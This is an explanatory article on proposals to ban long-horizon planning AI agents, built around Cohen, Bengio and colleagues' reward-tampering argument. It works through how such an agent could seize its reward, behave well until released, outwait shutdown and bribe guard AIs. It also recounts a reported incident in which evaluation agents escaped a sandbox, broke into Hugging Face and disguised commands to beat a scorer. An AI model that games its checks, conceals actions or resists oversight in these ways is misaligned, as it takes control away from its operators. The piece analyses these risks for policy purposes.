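# Proposals to ban or restrict AI agents that plan over long horizons

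## The 2024 proposal and the ideas it builds on

An AI agent that plans over a long horizon chooses what to do now by predicting which course of action will best serve a goal months or years later. Since 2022, some researchers have suggested that the law should ban the most capable agents of this kind, or tightly control the computing power and models needed to build them. They fear that escaping human control would help such an agent achieve its goal, and that nobody could safely test for this beforehand.

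Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a definite proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article published in *Science* on 5 April 2024. They said governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs) and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. An LTPA is, roughly, an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long horizon. Michael Cohen was a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal; and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield.

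### An agent that runs a shop

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Strictly, that includes a thermostat, but software that runs an online shop is a more useful example. It observes orders, stock levels, rivals' prices and customers' complaints, and it acts by setting prices, ordering stock, buying advertisements and writing to suppliers.

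Reward is a number the agent receives as it works, scoring how well it is doing. The shop example comes from the *Science* article. A passage reproduced in *Existential risks from AI* (2024), a blog post about the article, describes how a developer could designate money as the reward and so train an agent to maximise profit on a retail platform. Suppose the reward is each day's profit, as the shop's payment software records it.

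Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it earns more of this number. The agent starts with no information about how its actions affect profit. It raises the price of umbrellas and profit falls, then raises the price on a wet day and profit rises. After many thousands of trials, it prices umbrellas by the weather forecast. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen splits the work into learning how actions and past observations lead to later rewards, and then selecting the actions that maximise reward. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter trace the problem RL addresses to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients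 to cure the most.

*Existential risks from AI* disputes this picture of an agent pursuing reward. It argues that in psychology, reinforcement only makes a response more or less probable, whether or not the animal or machine values the reward. This is true of much of reinforcement learning. A shop agent could learn sound pricing habits in training without representing profit at all. But Cohen's argument is about agents that also plan. *Michael Cohen*, a short biography from LawZero, the safety research organisation that Bengio founded, limits his finding to advanced algorithms that plan explicitly and far ahead using a learned model of the world.

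Planning here means using such a model to predict the results of possible courses of action, then choosing the one with the best predicted result. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans with a model that its programmers supplied, since the rules of Go are known. No one can fully specify how retail works, so the shop agent has to learn its model from experience. A good enough model would include suppliers, tax inspectors, the payment software, and the people who can switch the agent off.

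The horizon is how far into the future consequences count in that comparison. A designer can impose a hard limit, so that only rewards within, say, the current day count at all; researchers call an agent with a short limit *myopic*. Another common device is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, so the agent ranks plans by the expected value of

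r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. Suppose the shop agent has two investments in view. A warehouse costs $5,000 today and adds $100 to profit every day from tomorrow onwards. A price war loses $100 a day for a year, drives the shop's rivals out of business, and then brings in an extra $1,000 a day for good.

| Discount factor per day | Weight of $1 earned in 30 days | Weight of $1 earned in a year | Net value of the warehouse | Net value of the price war |
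| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | $0.04 | practically nothing | −$4,100 | −$1,000 |
| 0.99 | $0.74 | $0.03 | +$4,900 | about −$7,200 |
| 0.999 | $0.97 | $0.69 | +$94,900 | about +$663,500 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent turns down both investments. With 0.99, it builds the warehouse but doesn't start the price war. With 0.999, it does both, and the price war is worth about seven times as much as the warehouse. The agent's intelligence, reward and market are the same in every row. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10, 100 and 1,000 days here. The length of a step matters as much as the factor. If the agent made a decision every second, a factor of 0.999 would give it a horizon of about 17 minutes.

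The proposal singles out the long horizon because plans that gather resources and remove obstacles tend, like the price war, to bring losses early and gains late. *Existential risks from AI* quotes the *Science* passage on the extreme case, an agent "acquiring extensive resources and taking control over all human infrastructure", after which it can set its own reward without interference. The shop agent would hold the payment software's record at its highest possible value and keep everybody else away from it.

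### From an incentive to a prohibition

The people who run the shop can withhold reward, retrain the agent or shut it down. Each of these lowers the total reward that an agent maximising reward over a long period can expect. A plan that removes people's power to interfere therefore scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that doesn't. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. They extend the point, including the incentive to deceive, from RL agents to LTPAs in general. In a September 2024 interview on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Cohen gave a shorter version of the argument. He said that very advanced RL agents are likely to be extremely competent at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it. He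 added that this version was "not quite careful enough", but that the longer argument supports it.

Regulators ordinarily find out whether a product is dangerous by having it tested. But CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, asks how testers can learn whether a system would try to bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. They could offer a fake opportunity in a simulation, but an agent that recognises the simulation has every reason to behave well until its developer releases it. Cohen expects that tricking agents in this way could work for years, through hundreds of papers, and then fail with the first agent able to detect it.

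Cohen and his co-authors argue that if no test can show that a capable LTPA is safe, and nobody knows how to build one that would decline the chance to escape, then a government that waits for evidence of danger will act only after a dangerous agent exists. They want the prohibition in place before then, backed by mandatory reporting and controls on production. They do not intend it to be permanent, and Cohen said in the interview that governments should relax the rules once better theory makes it possible to be confident that a given LTPA is safe.

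The claims about incentives, about testing, and about the lack of a recipe for a safe LTPA are technical, and a proof or an experiment could overturn them. The demand for a legal ban also needs a premise that no experiment can supply, which is that when nobody can show that a possibly catastrophic machine is safe, the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to build it. A reader could accept all the technical claims and still reject the ban because it would rule out too many useful systems or because governments could not enforce it. The case for the ban does not require proof that every capable LTPA would escape. Cohen says that some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", and he admits that the rule would prohibit some harmless systems, but he argues that developers cannot at present tell the harmless ones from the others.

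### What the authors did not claim

The five authors did not think that the systems of 2024 were dangerous in this way. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that current chatbots were technically RL agents, because developers had trained them partly on human ratings. But he called them weak RL agents and said their strength came from imitating human text.

Cohen and his co-authors also could not say when a dangerous system would arrive. Cohen accepted training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a crude measure of capability. When pressed for a level below which a system is surely harmless, he suggested "10 to the 20 something" operations, then perhaps "10 to the 30 something", and said the answer would become clearer in the next few years. The second guess is about ten billion times the first. A legislator could not have written either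 into a statute with much confidence, and Cohen did not claim otherwise.

They also expected a ban to need other institutions to support it. Cohen mentioned treaties with other countries and ways to verify compliance. He also thought the idea might need more careful academic scrutiny before any legislature passed a law strong enough to solve the problem.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The technical core of the proposal comes from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, and find that it can never tell whether its goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal reports. In the shop, every reward so far fits both the hypothesis that reward follows profit and the hypothesis that it follows the figure in the payment software, and no observation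 can refute the second. Under some further assumptions about the agent and its surroundings, a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the delivery of its own reward, which researchers call wireheading.

Discussion of policy followed within weeks. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, Cohen asked whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody ever deploys such agents. In their October 2022 article for The Conversation, he and Hutter tentatively suggested banning artificial agents that use a great deal of computation to plan far ahead in settings where people are present. The long horizon and the large amount of computation are also elements of the 2024 proposal. The article lacked the claim that tests cannot show that such agents are safe, so a sceptical official could have answered that developers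 should simply test them.

Bengio arrived at a ban by considering a wider set of dangers. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May 2023, he defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argues only that people could build one. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon outdo people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned, and read faster than any human. Developers already know how to train goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning. He concludes that a superintelligent, goal-directed AI is possible, and that it would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed the well-being of humanity. To the objection that engineers may learn to align such a system with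 human values, he replies that they have not done so yet, and that the difference in power between the system and people could amplify a slight misalignment.

He then describes several ways the possibility could become real. A person who wants to kill on a large scale could build a rogue AI on purpose once the method is public. A company or an army could produce one by accident, because a system pursuing an innocent goal may adopt harmful subgoals. Bengio imagines a military AI, ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks, that comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Competition between firms and between states would favour more autonomous systems. He also lists wireheading, which he explains with the experiment that gave it its name, in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it dies of hunger or thirst. He draws a closer analogy with corporations, which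 society tells to maximise profit within the law as a proxy for supplying useful things. Some of them lobby to change the law that defines this task.

Bengio wrote that a good start would be to ban powerful AI systems with autonomy and agency through national regulation and international agreements. He suggested a threshold of "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest model. The article he co-signed eleven months later is narrower in one respect, since it targets planning over a long horizon instead of agency in general. It also replaces the named model with a level of capability that regulators would have to estimate. Malicious builders matter less to its argument, which is based on incentives and applies equally when everyone involved means no harm, though strict control of the necessary resources would hinder them too.

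### How the proposal departed from regulation by testing

Governments, meanwhile, were focusing on tests. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) required AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government. On 1 April 2024, four days before the *Science* article came out, the United States and Britain signed an agreement, announced in the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). Their AI safety institutes would develop tests for the most advanced models together, exchange staff, and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model.

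Under this kind of approach, the developer builds a system first, and officials learn from tests what it can do. Cohen and colleagues do not object to this for systems that testers can examine safely, and Cohen has said that more openness about companies' safety tests could help in the interim. But they argue that officials could learn almost nothing from a good test result for a sufficiently capable LTPA, so the decision has to come before training. Officials would have to base it on what they can know at that point, chiefly the algorithm's purpose and the resources going into it.

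US President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. He later changed course and signed an order in 2026 that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring formal licensing or preclearance.

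## Why a reward-maximising agent would have reason to seize its reward

People can cut off the shop agent's reward, so the agent would get more reward if it could stop them. But it might never realise this, or might judge the attempt too risky. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out six assumptions under which a sufficiently advanced agent would realise this, try to stop people and succeed. Cohen defines "sufficiently advanced" in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* as able to take over the world. The agent would have to control enough infrastructure that people could not destroy it even with conventional weapons. He does not expect AI with only human-level ability to manage this.

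### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter introduce the argument with an imaginary "magic box" that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent picks actions to make its reward as high as possible.

The magic box's number is always right, so the example sets aside the worry that operators will reward the wrong thing. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he isn't fond of "specification gaming", a common term for earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend, because it implies that they could avoid the problem by specifying the reward correctly. In this example they have specified it perfectly, but the number still has to reach the agent through a camera and some wiring.

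After a while the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the box hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. On the camera hypothesis, reward equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is nearer to the agent's own computation.) Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after any run of data:

P(box | data) / P(camera | data) = [P(box) / P(camera)] × [P(data | box) / P(data | camera)]

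The first ratio on the right is the odds the agent started with. The second compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the rewards the agent received. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predicted the same rewards, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many rewards the agent receives.

The agent can test the two hypotheses with an experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent has a sheet of paper marked 0.9 hung in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. When the agent receives 0.9, it discards the box hypothesis and from then on tries to maximise the number in front of the camera, whatever happens to the world. The shop agent could run the same test by entering a fictitious one-dollar sale in the payment software and checking whether its reward goes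 up.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent that paper doesn't count, by holding up sheets of paper during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the operators would have to send the mark somehow, say by pressing a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is slightly more complicated and still fits all the data. He conceded that enough tricks like this might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would be interested in people looking into it.

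### The six assumptions

To think of using the sheet of paper, the agent has to form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person can. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can do well only if it spends the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns points and testing those guesses. His essay adds an agent treating a depressed patient, which could hardly outperform a human therapist without forming equally good hypotheses about the causes of the depression. Some researchers object that a trained system need not aim at reward at all, which is a dispute about how real models turn out.

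The agent must also act rationally under uncertainty, gathering information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than another and the agent cares about only five more rewards, a test is not worthwhile. If the two are comparably plausible, the test takes little effort and the agent will be acting for years, it should run the test. Cohen expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that satisfy this assumption, though he does not consider it certain, because he has designed a theoretical agent that violates it.

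The argument also works only if the agent doesn't start out so biased against the camera hypothesis that it never tests it. A chess program probably would be that biased, because "reward comes from winning" is a very simple account of its experience, while the rival account has to include the Earth, a computer simulating the game and the memory cell that records the result. The shop agent already has to understand computers, payments and people to do its job, so the rival account adds little complexity. Cohen also argues that an agent that dismisses reasonable hypotheses without evidence would probably do so in general, which would make it less competent.

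That last argument is weaker than the others. An agent could be open-minded about suppliers and umbrellas but dogmatic about where its reward comes from. Cohen supports the link between dogmatism and incompetence by pointing to human history, and nobody can measure this bias in an agent that doesn't exist yet.

The experiment must also be cheap. A sheet of paper costs next to nothing, and Cohen doubts that human operators could foresee and block every cheap experiment open to an agent cleverer than they are. In an appendix to his essay, he concedes that the original argument omitted the condition that the experiment be possible. An agent that knows it will never see its reward again cannot compare the two hypotheses. If it gave weight to both, it would try to satisfy both, putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it while also improving the world. Cohen excuses the omission "on a technicality",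 since one can call the cost of an impossible experiment infinite. The omission still matters, because a developer can choose to stop supplying reward once training is over. Cohen expects few developers to do so without a good reason, since continual learning makes agents more capable.

Under these four assumptions, an agent would tamper with its reward if it could. The University of Oxford's summary adds two more assumptions for the conclusion that the agent would then outcompete people for energy and other resources: a feasible route to control exists, and the agent can beat its human opponents.

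As for how an agent could take control, Cohen and his co-authors assume that one with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. This is a strong assumption, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible is poor evidence that any particular scheme would work. But it is easier to accept for an agent that can send messages, spend money and run code than for one that can only move chess pieces.

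The assumption about opponents is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at a game, if winning is possible. This is close to true by definition, since Cohen defines a sufficiently advanced agent as one able to take over the world. He writes that the assumption amounts to saying "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept. The six assumptions leave open when anyone will build such an agent.

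Cohen estimated how often each assumption would fail to hold if people legally ran very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. He made these estimates for an essay competition about the risk of catastrophe from AI, and deliberately leaned towards optimism.

| Assumption | A case in which it could fail | Cohen's optimistic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level hypothesis-forming | An agent that can earn its reward without investigating where it comes from | 10% chance that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
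| Rational action under uncertainty | An agent built to be extremely pessimistic | 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% |
| No strong bias against the camera hypothesis | An agent that has only ever played chess | 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% |
| Cheap experiments | An agent with a short horizon, or one that no longer sees its reward | 30% chance that it fails for at least 30% |
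| A feasible route to control | An agent sealed in a room with its operator | 15% chance that it fails for at least 10% |
| Ability to beat human opponents | An agent that has difficulty outwitting people in a contest for resources and infrastructure | 5% chance that it fails for at least 1% |

He gave a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent would violate at least one assumption. These estimates are one researcher's judgements and are not based on experiments, but they show where he thinks the argument is most vulnerable.

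### How the horizon changes the sum

An agent can satisfy all the assumptions about learning and still find that seizure doesn't pay. Suppose it earns 0.7 per step for as long as it cooperates. An attempt at seizure takes 8 steps, during which it earns nothing. With probability *p* the attempt succeeds, and the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 on every remaining step. Otherwise people shut it down and it never earns anything again. Over a horizon of *N* steps, with no discounting, cooperation is worth 0.7*N* and seizure is worth *p*(*N* − 8). Seizure pays when

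*p* > 0.7*N* / (*N* − 8)

| Horizon in steps | Reward from cooperating | Reward from certain success | Seizure pays when *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | never pays |
| 27 | 18.9 | 19 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 35 | 42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 70 | 92 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 992 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 9,992 | 0.70 |

With a horizon of 26 steps or fewer, even a guaranteed success isn't worth the 8 lost steps. As the horizon grows, those steps matter less, so the agent needs a lower chance of success to justify the attempt. The required chance never falls below 0.7, the share of the maximum reward that the agent can get honestly. A long horizon makes up for the delay but not for a failed attempt, so the agent still needs good odds. Cohen (2026) included this condition in *The loss of control of AI*, the abstract of a talk he gave in March, writing that RL agents have an incentive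 to secure complete control over their reward "if they can confidently do so".

A developer could make seizing the reward less attractive by giving the agent higher rewards for its work. At 0.95 per step, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps would need a probability of success of about 0.96 for the attempt to be worthwhile. But a reward that is nearly always close to the maximum leaves little room to distinguish good work from excellent work, which is what the developer wanted the reward for.

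The calculation so far also assumes that humans won't switch off a cooperative agent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) instead models an agent that faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown by humans at each step unless it has already taken over. The off-switch makes people safer, but it also reduces the reward the agent can expect from cooperating. If the chance of shutdown is one in a thousand at each step, the expected reward from cooperating for 1,000 steps in the example falls from 700 to about 443, so seizure has the higher expected reward when *p* exceeds about 0.45.

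The same analysis represents an aligned agent, one whose goals respect human interests, by assigning confrontation a penalty larger than any possible gain. In the model, such an agent cooperates however far ahead it plans. Developers would like to have this kind of agent, but the analysis includes no method of training one.

An agent may also do better by waiting. Suppose the earlier agent, which runs no risk of shutdown while it cooperates, puts its chance of success at 0.6 today but expects it to reach 0.95 after another 100 steps. An immediate attempt is worth 595, less than the 700 it would get from cooperating throughout. If it cooperates for 100 steps and then makes its attempt, it can expect about 917, and during those steps it behaves just like an agent that will never try.

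The horizon also determines whether the agent tests the camera hypothesis at all. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of only 1%, would lose one step's reward by testing it, and puts its chance of successful seizure at 0.9. Over 1,000 steps, seizure would be worth about 193 more than cooperation if the hypothesis is true. One per cent of that is 1.9, well above the 0.7 the agent would lose by testing. The test is worth running at any probability above about 1 in 275. Over 10 steps it's never worth running, because the agent could gain nothing by acting on the result. This is why Cohen says a short horizon casts serious doubt on the assumption that the agent can experiment with little loss of reward. He also warns that if a clock ends the period in which rewards count, the agent may gain by breaking the clock, so designers should ask how long that would take as well as how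 long it would take to conquer the world.

### Why the agent would not stop at the camera

The hosts of Hear This Idea objected to Cohen that hanging up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it, or altering the memory cell that stores the reward, is far easier than taking over the world, so an agent that could get all the reward it wanted this way might leave everybody else alone. Cohen answered that people would notice the hack and shut the agent down. The agent would predict this, and a day of perfect reward followed by nothing is a poor result for an agent that counts years of reward. Under any hypothesis about where reward comes from, the hack is therefore worthwhile only if nobody can undo it.

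Cohen and Hutter then argue that such an agent would never consider its reward secure. Something could always damage the camera, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human, and the agent could always use more energy to make that less likely. Cohen gave the hosts the example of a defence against comets. If it cut the chance of losing the reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, an agent that only maximises reward would build it. The gain over a million steps is less than one step's reward, but the agent values energy only as a means to reward, so it has no reason to forgo even that. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and they may want to take back infrastructure the agent has taken from them.

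A commenter on Cohen's essay could follow the argument as far as tampering but did not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. The objection has some force, because an agent that has secured its camera has reason to make the planet uninhabitable only if removing people always lowers the total risk to its reward, and removing people is itself risky. Cohen made a similar point when the hosts asked why the agent wouldn't take its own computer apart to get at the reward more directly. He said that once an agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, doing things that nobody has done before becomes less attractive. By the same reasoning, an agent with an impregnable fortress might leave a harmless population alone for a long time. But those people would already have lost control, and their survival would depend on how much trouble the agent estimated they could cause.

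Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that using other AI systems to guard against a reward-maximising agent doesn't work if the guards are RL agents too, because a more powerful agent can always offer them more than people can. It could set their reward to the maximum along with its own if they agreed not to intervene. If two agents were equally matched, he expects they would share the gains and leave people out, since a defence against comets, for example, would protect both agents.

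He treats this bargain as very simple, but a guard would have to make the same calculation as the agent in the example. It would earn a decent reward for reporting the plot, so to accept the offer it would have to be confident that the plot would succeed and that a much more powerful agent would keep its promise afterwards. Guards that doubted either point could still be useful, but their operators would be relying on doubts that might fade as the agents became more capable.

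### From reward to other goals

The *Science* article covers more than RL agents. An LTPA can pursue any goal over a long horizon and doesn't need to receive rewards. How well the argument applies to an LTPA without rewards depends on how the agent gets its goal.

Many agents would have to learn their goals from evidence. Instead of giving rewards, a developer could let the agent watch the choices of a person who is trying to make the world better, or tell it how good the world would have been if it had acted differently. Cohen argues in an appendix to his essay that the problem doesn't depend mainly on the kind of evidence. An agent that has to learn how the world works must consider many hypotheses, including some in which its goal is just to control whatever supplies the evidence. If the shop agent learned its goal from a log of the manager's decisions, it would have reason to find out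 what happens when somebody edits the log. The six assumptions apply here much as they do to reward, so the extended argument is about as well supported as the original. An exception is an agent that learns from people telling it how promising each of its actions looks to them. Cohen thinks it will end up choosing what a person would have chosen, which makes it no more capable than an imitation of that person.

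Developers might instead write the goal directly into the program, leaving the agent with no evidence to tamper with. Cohen accepts that this would make a difference. He thinks it helps explain why most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits, since instinct supplied many of their goals. But he doubts that anyone can do it for an agent in the real world. A program can compute a score from what the agent observes, such as the delivery scans that reach the shop's computer, but the agent then gains by faking the scans. To score the deliveries themselves, the program would need a correct model of the world to locate them in, and no programmer can write one.

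This is also Cohen's reply to earlier work by Everitt and colleagues (2021). *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) explains that they distinguished tampering with the function that computes reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. Cohen thinks the first is not a real problem for an agent that plans with a model and already knows its reward function, because such an agent has no reason to model the function as something it could change. The second is the same as the camera problem, and he says their remedy for it works only if the designers can give the agent a perfect model of its surroundings.

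His position depends on there being no known way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that follows it as intended. He acknowledged on Hear This Idea that this may well be possible, but said he had seen no convincing proposal. Language models now carry out written instructions every day, but it will take experiments to find out whether training has given them the goal in the instruction or something that has only coincided with it so far.

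If somebody did make "parcels delivered on time" the real goal of a long-term planner, the planner would have no reward to seize, and the derivation from the six assumptions would no longer apply. But people could still switch it off, and then it would deliver no parcels. The conclusion would now depend on instrumental convergence, the broader and older idea that power is useful for almost any goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* credits Turner and colleagues (2023) with working out formal conditions under which seeking power is optimal, because keeping more options open helps with many different objectives.

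This idea has weaker support. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised it and found at least some truth in it. He concluded that it may not predict much, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He found it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Cohen and his co-authors are concerned with such agents, so this exception supports their argument more than Tarsney's general doubt weakens it.

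*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more damaging objection. Showing that power would help an agent achieve a goal does not show that the agent will pursue power, since agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that the agent cares so little about the consequences that it would completely disempower humanity to achieve its goal. The objection does little to weaken the argument about RL agents, because a reward maximiser cares only about its reward, which does not depend on people's freedom once the agent controls it. The extension to LTPAs is more vulnerable. By definition an LTPA ranks plans by how well they serve a given goal, but the goal could be "deliver the parcels and leave people in charge". If developers could reliably install a goal like that, the agent would have no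 reason to seize anything.

An agent could also have reason to seize control of its reward without caring about reward. A commenter on Cohen's essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, though the operators would lose control of the button in either case.

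### What legislators need from the argument

The case for a ban requires only that some capable LTPAs would seize control and that nobody can yet tell which. Officials could try to sort them using the six assumptions as a checklist. Before training begins, they could find out what planning horizon the developer has written into the algorithm, what actions the agent will be able to take, and whether it will keep receiving reward once deployed. These facts would be enough to clear some designs, but they would not show how strongly the finished agent will be biased against the camera hypothesis or how it will rate its own chances. In the 1,000-step example, an agent that puts its chance of success at 0.70 cooperates to the end, while an otherwise identical agent that puts it at 0.72 tries to seize control. The decision depends on the agent's own estimate, which may differ from the officials'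 and may change as the agent learns.

A developer who could show that one of the assumptions fails for a particular design would have a good answer to this argument, but not a complete defence of the design. Cohen notes in his essay that an agent with no incentive to gain power might still seek it because its training worked imperfectly. He expects such failures to become rarer as agents improve, but thinks it hard to be more than about 97% confident that none will occur.

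## Whether today's models behave as the argument assumes

Cohen's argument concerns an agent that chooses its actions because it expects them to bring reward. Developers reward some of a language model's outputs during training, but they don't write that motive into it, and they then have to find out what kind of system they have produced. Critics say this system need not care about reward at all. In April 2024 there was little evidence either way, but models now carry out long tasks on their own, and some of them cheat.

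### Reward as a training signal

Suppose a developer trains a language model to write programs. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model usually doesn't see the scores. After training ends, it continues to write programs without being scored.

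*Existential risks from AI*, which appeared on the blog Judgment Misguided eleven days after the *Science* article, relies on this picture to object that a trained machine need not value its reward. The post grants that engineers could build a system that valued reinforcement for its own sake, but argues that such a system would do its job no better, and might do it worse if it looked for other sources of reward. It adds that engineers who wanted a self-interested machine could also give it a sense of morality, with a fixed weight on other people's interests. The claim about performance needs a proper answer, but the suggestion about morality assumes that somebody knows how to install such a weight, which Cohen denies.

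The AI researcher Alex Turner had made a similar case in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thought the word "reward" misleads people, because reward updates a system's thinking and need not be something the system pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the essay for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. It also mentions a well-known example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which had worked just as well in training.

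The coin example uses Cohen's own reasoning against his argument. His agent cannot tell from past rewards whether its goal is the number on the box or the number at the camera. Likewise, nobody can tell from a model's training rewards which of many goals or habits it has learned. It may have learned to maximise reward for as long as possible, but training does not have to produce that goal.

Cohen replies that better training should select for something close to the agent the argument assumes. He told the Center for AI Policy that RL algorithms are meant to make an agent pick actions that maximise reward, and that an algorithm that considers many hypotheses about what earns reward will do better in a complicated world. Højmark and colleagues argue something similar about language models. Graders reward different things in different tasks, but working out what the grader rewards and then doing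 it scores well in almost all of them, so training on a wide range of tasks favours that strategy. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about exams, graders and software tests before they receive any reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce the strategy from scratch.

This is a fair reply to the claim about performance. A model that aims to please the grader will score the same as one that aims to do what the user wants if the grader is perfect, and higher if the grader sometimes passes bad work. In the second case, training favours the model that aims to please the grader, and it would also favour tampering with the grader if the model tried this in training and it raised its score. But the reply doesn't establish that a trained model will aim for reward years ahead, because a habit of pleasing whoever marks the current task would have scored just as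 well.

In 2024 Cohen conceded that chatbots were only weak RL agents, calling them "a kind of unholy hybrid" and blaming the quality of the RL algorithms. He also thought it plausible that imitation had given them abilities they did not normally use, since predicting an essay may take more skill than writing it. Retraining them towards another objective, he thought, might unlock those abilities. Developers have since done a great deal of such retraining. Højmark and colleagues describe the leading companies as continuing to scale up RL massively, so Cohen's concession applies to less of what they now build.

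### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, or "flag". OpenAI had left off the usual filters against hacking to see the models' full ability. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

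*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes the episode, drawing on OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board inside OpenAI, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They searched Hugging Face's systems for solutions and for details of the program that would score them. OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

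The economists Gans and Holden (2026) report in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many of the agents had already obtained their flags by unauthorised means. From what they had read about the benchmark, these agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they kept attacking other systems to look for ways to defeat the check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Hochberg adds that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, although OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

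OpenAI described the incident as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Hochberg replies that none of those events is unusual. Benchmarks often contain flawed or impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this one, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Developers build agents to persist, and OpenAI reported that its agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI had also trained the main model to collaborate with other agents.

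A strong habit of finishing tasks by any means could explain much of this without any notion of reward. It explains less well why the agents, once they had the flags the task asked for, kept working to satisfy a judge that they believed would look more closely. In Cohen's terms, they attended to the camera rather than the box. The incident is therefore good evidence that training can produce agents that treat passing a check as separate from doing what people asked, and that will break rules to pass.

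The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. The agents were trying to pass particular tasks in an evaluation that would soon end. Breaking into a company to learn how a scorer works is far less extreme than permanently taking over the scorer and defending it against its owners. The incident also doesn't show what led the agents to attempt concealment. Hochberg points out that they discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, and that the reports don't establish that training against a monitor had taught them to hide.

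### Bengio's explanation

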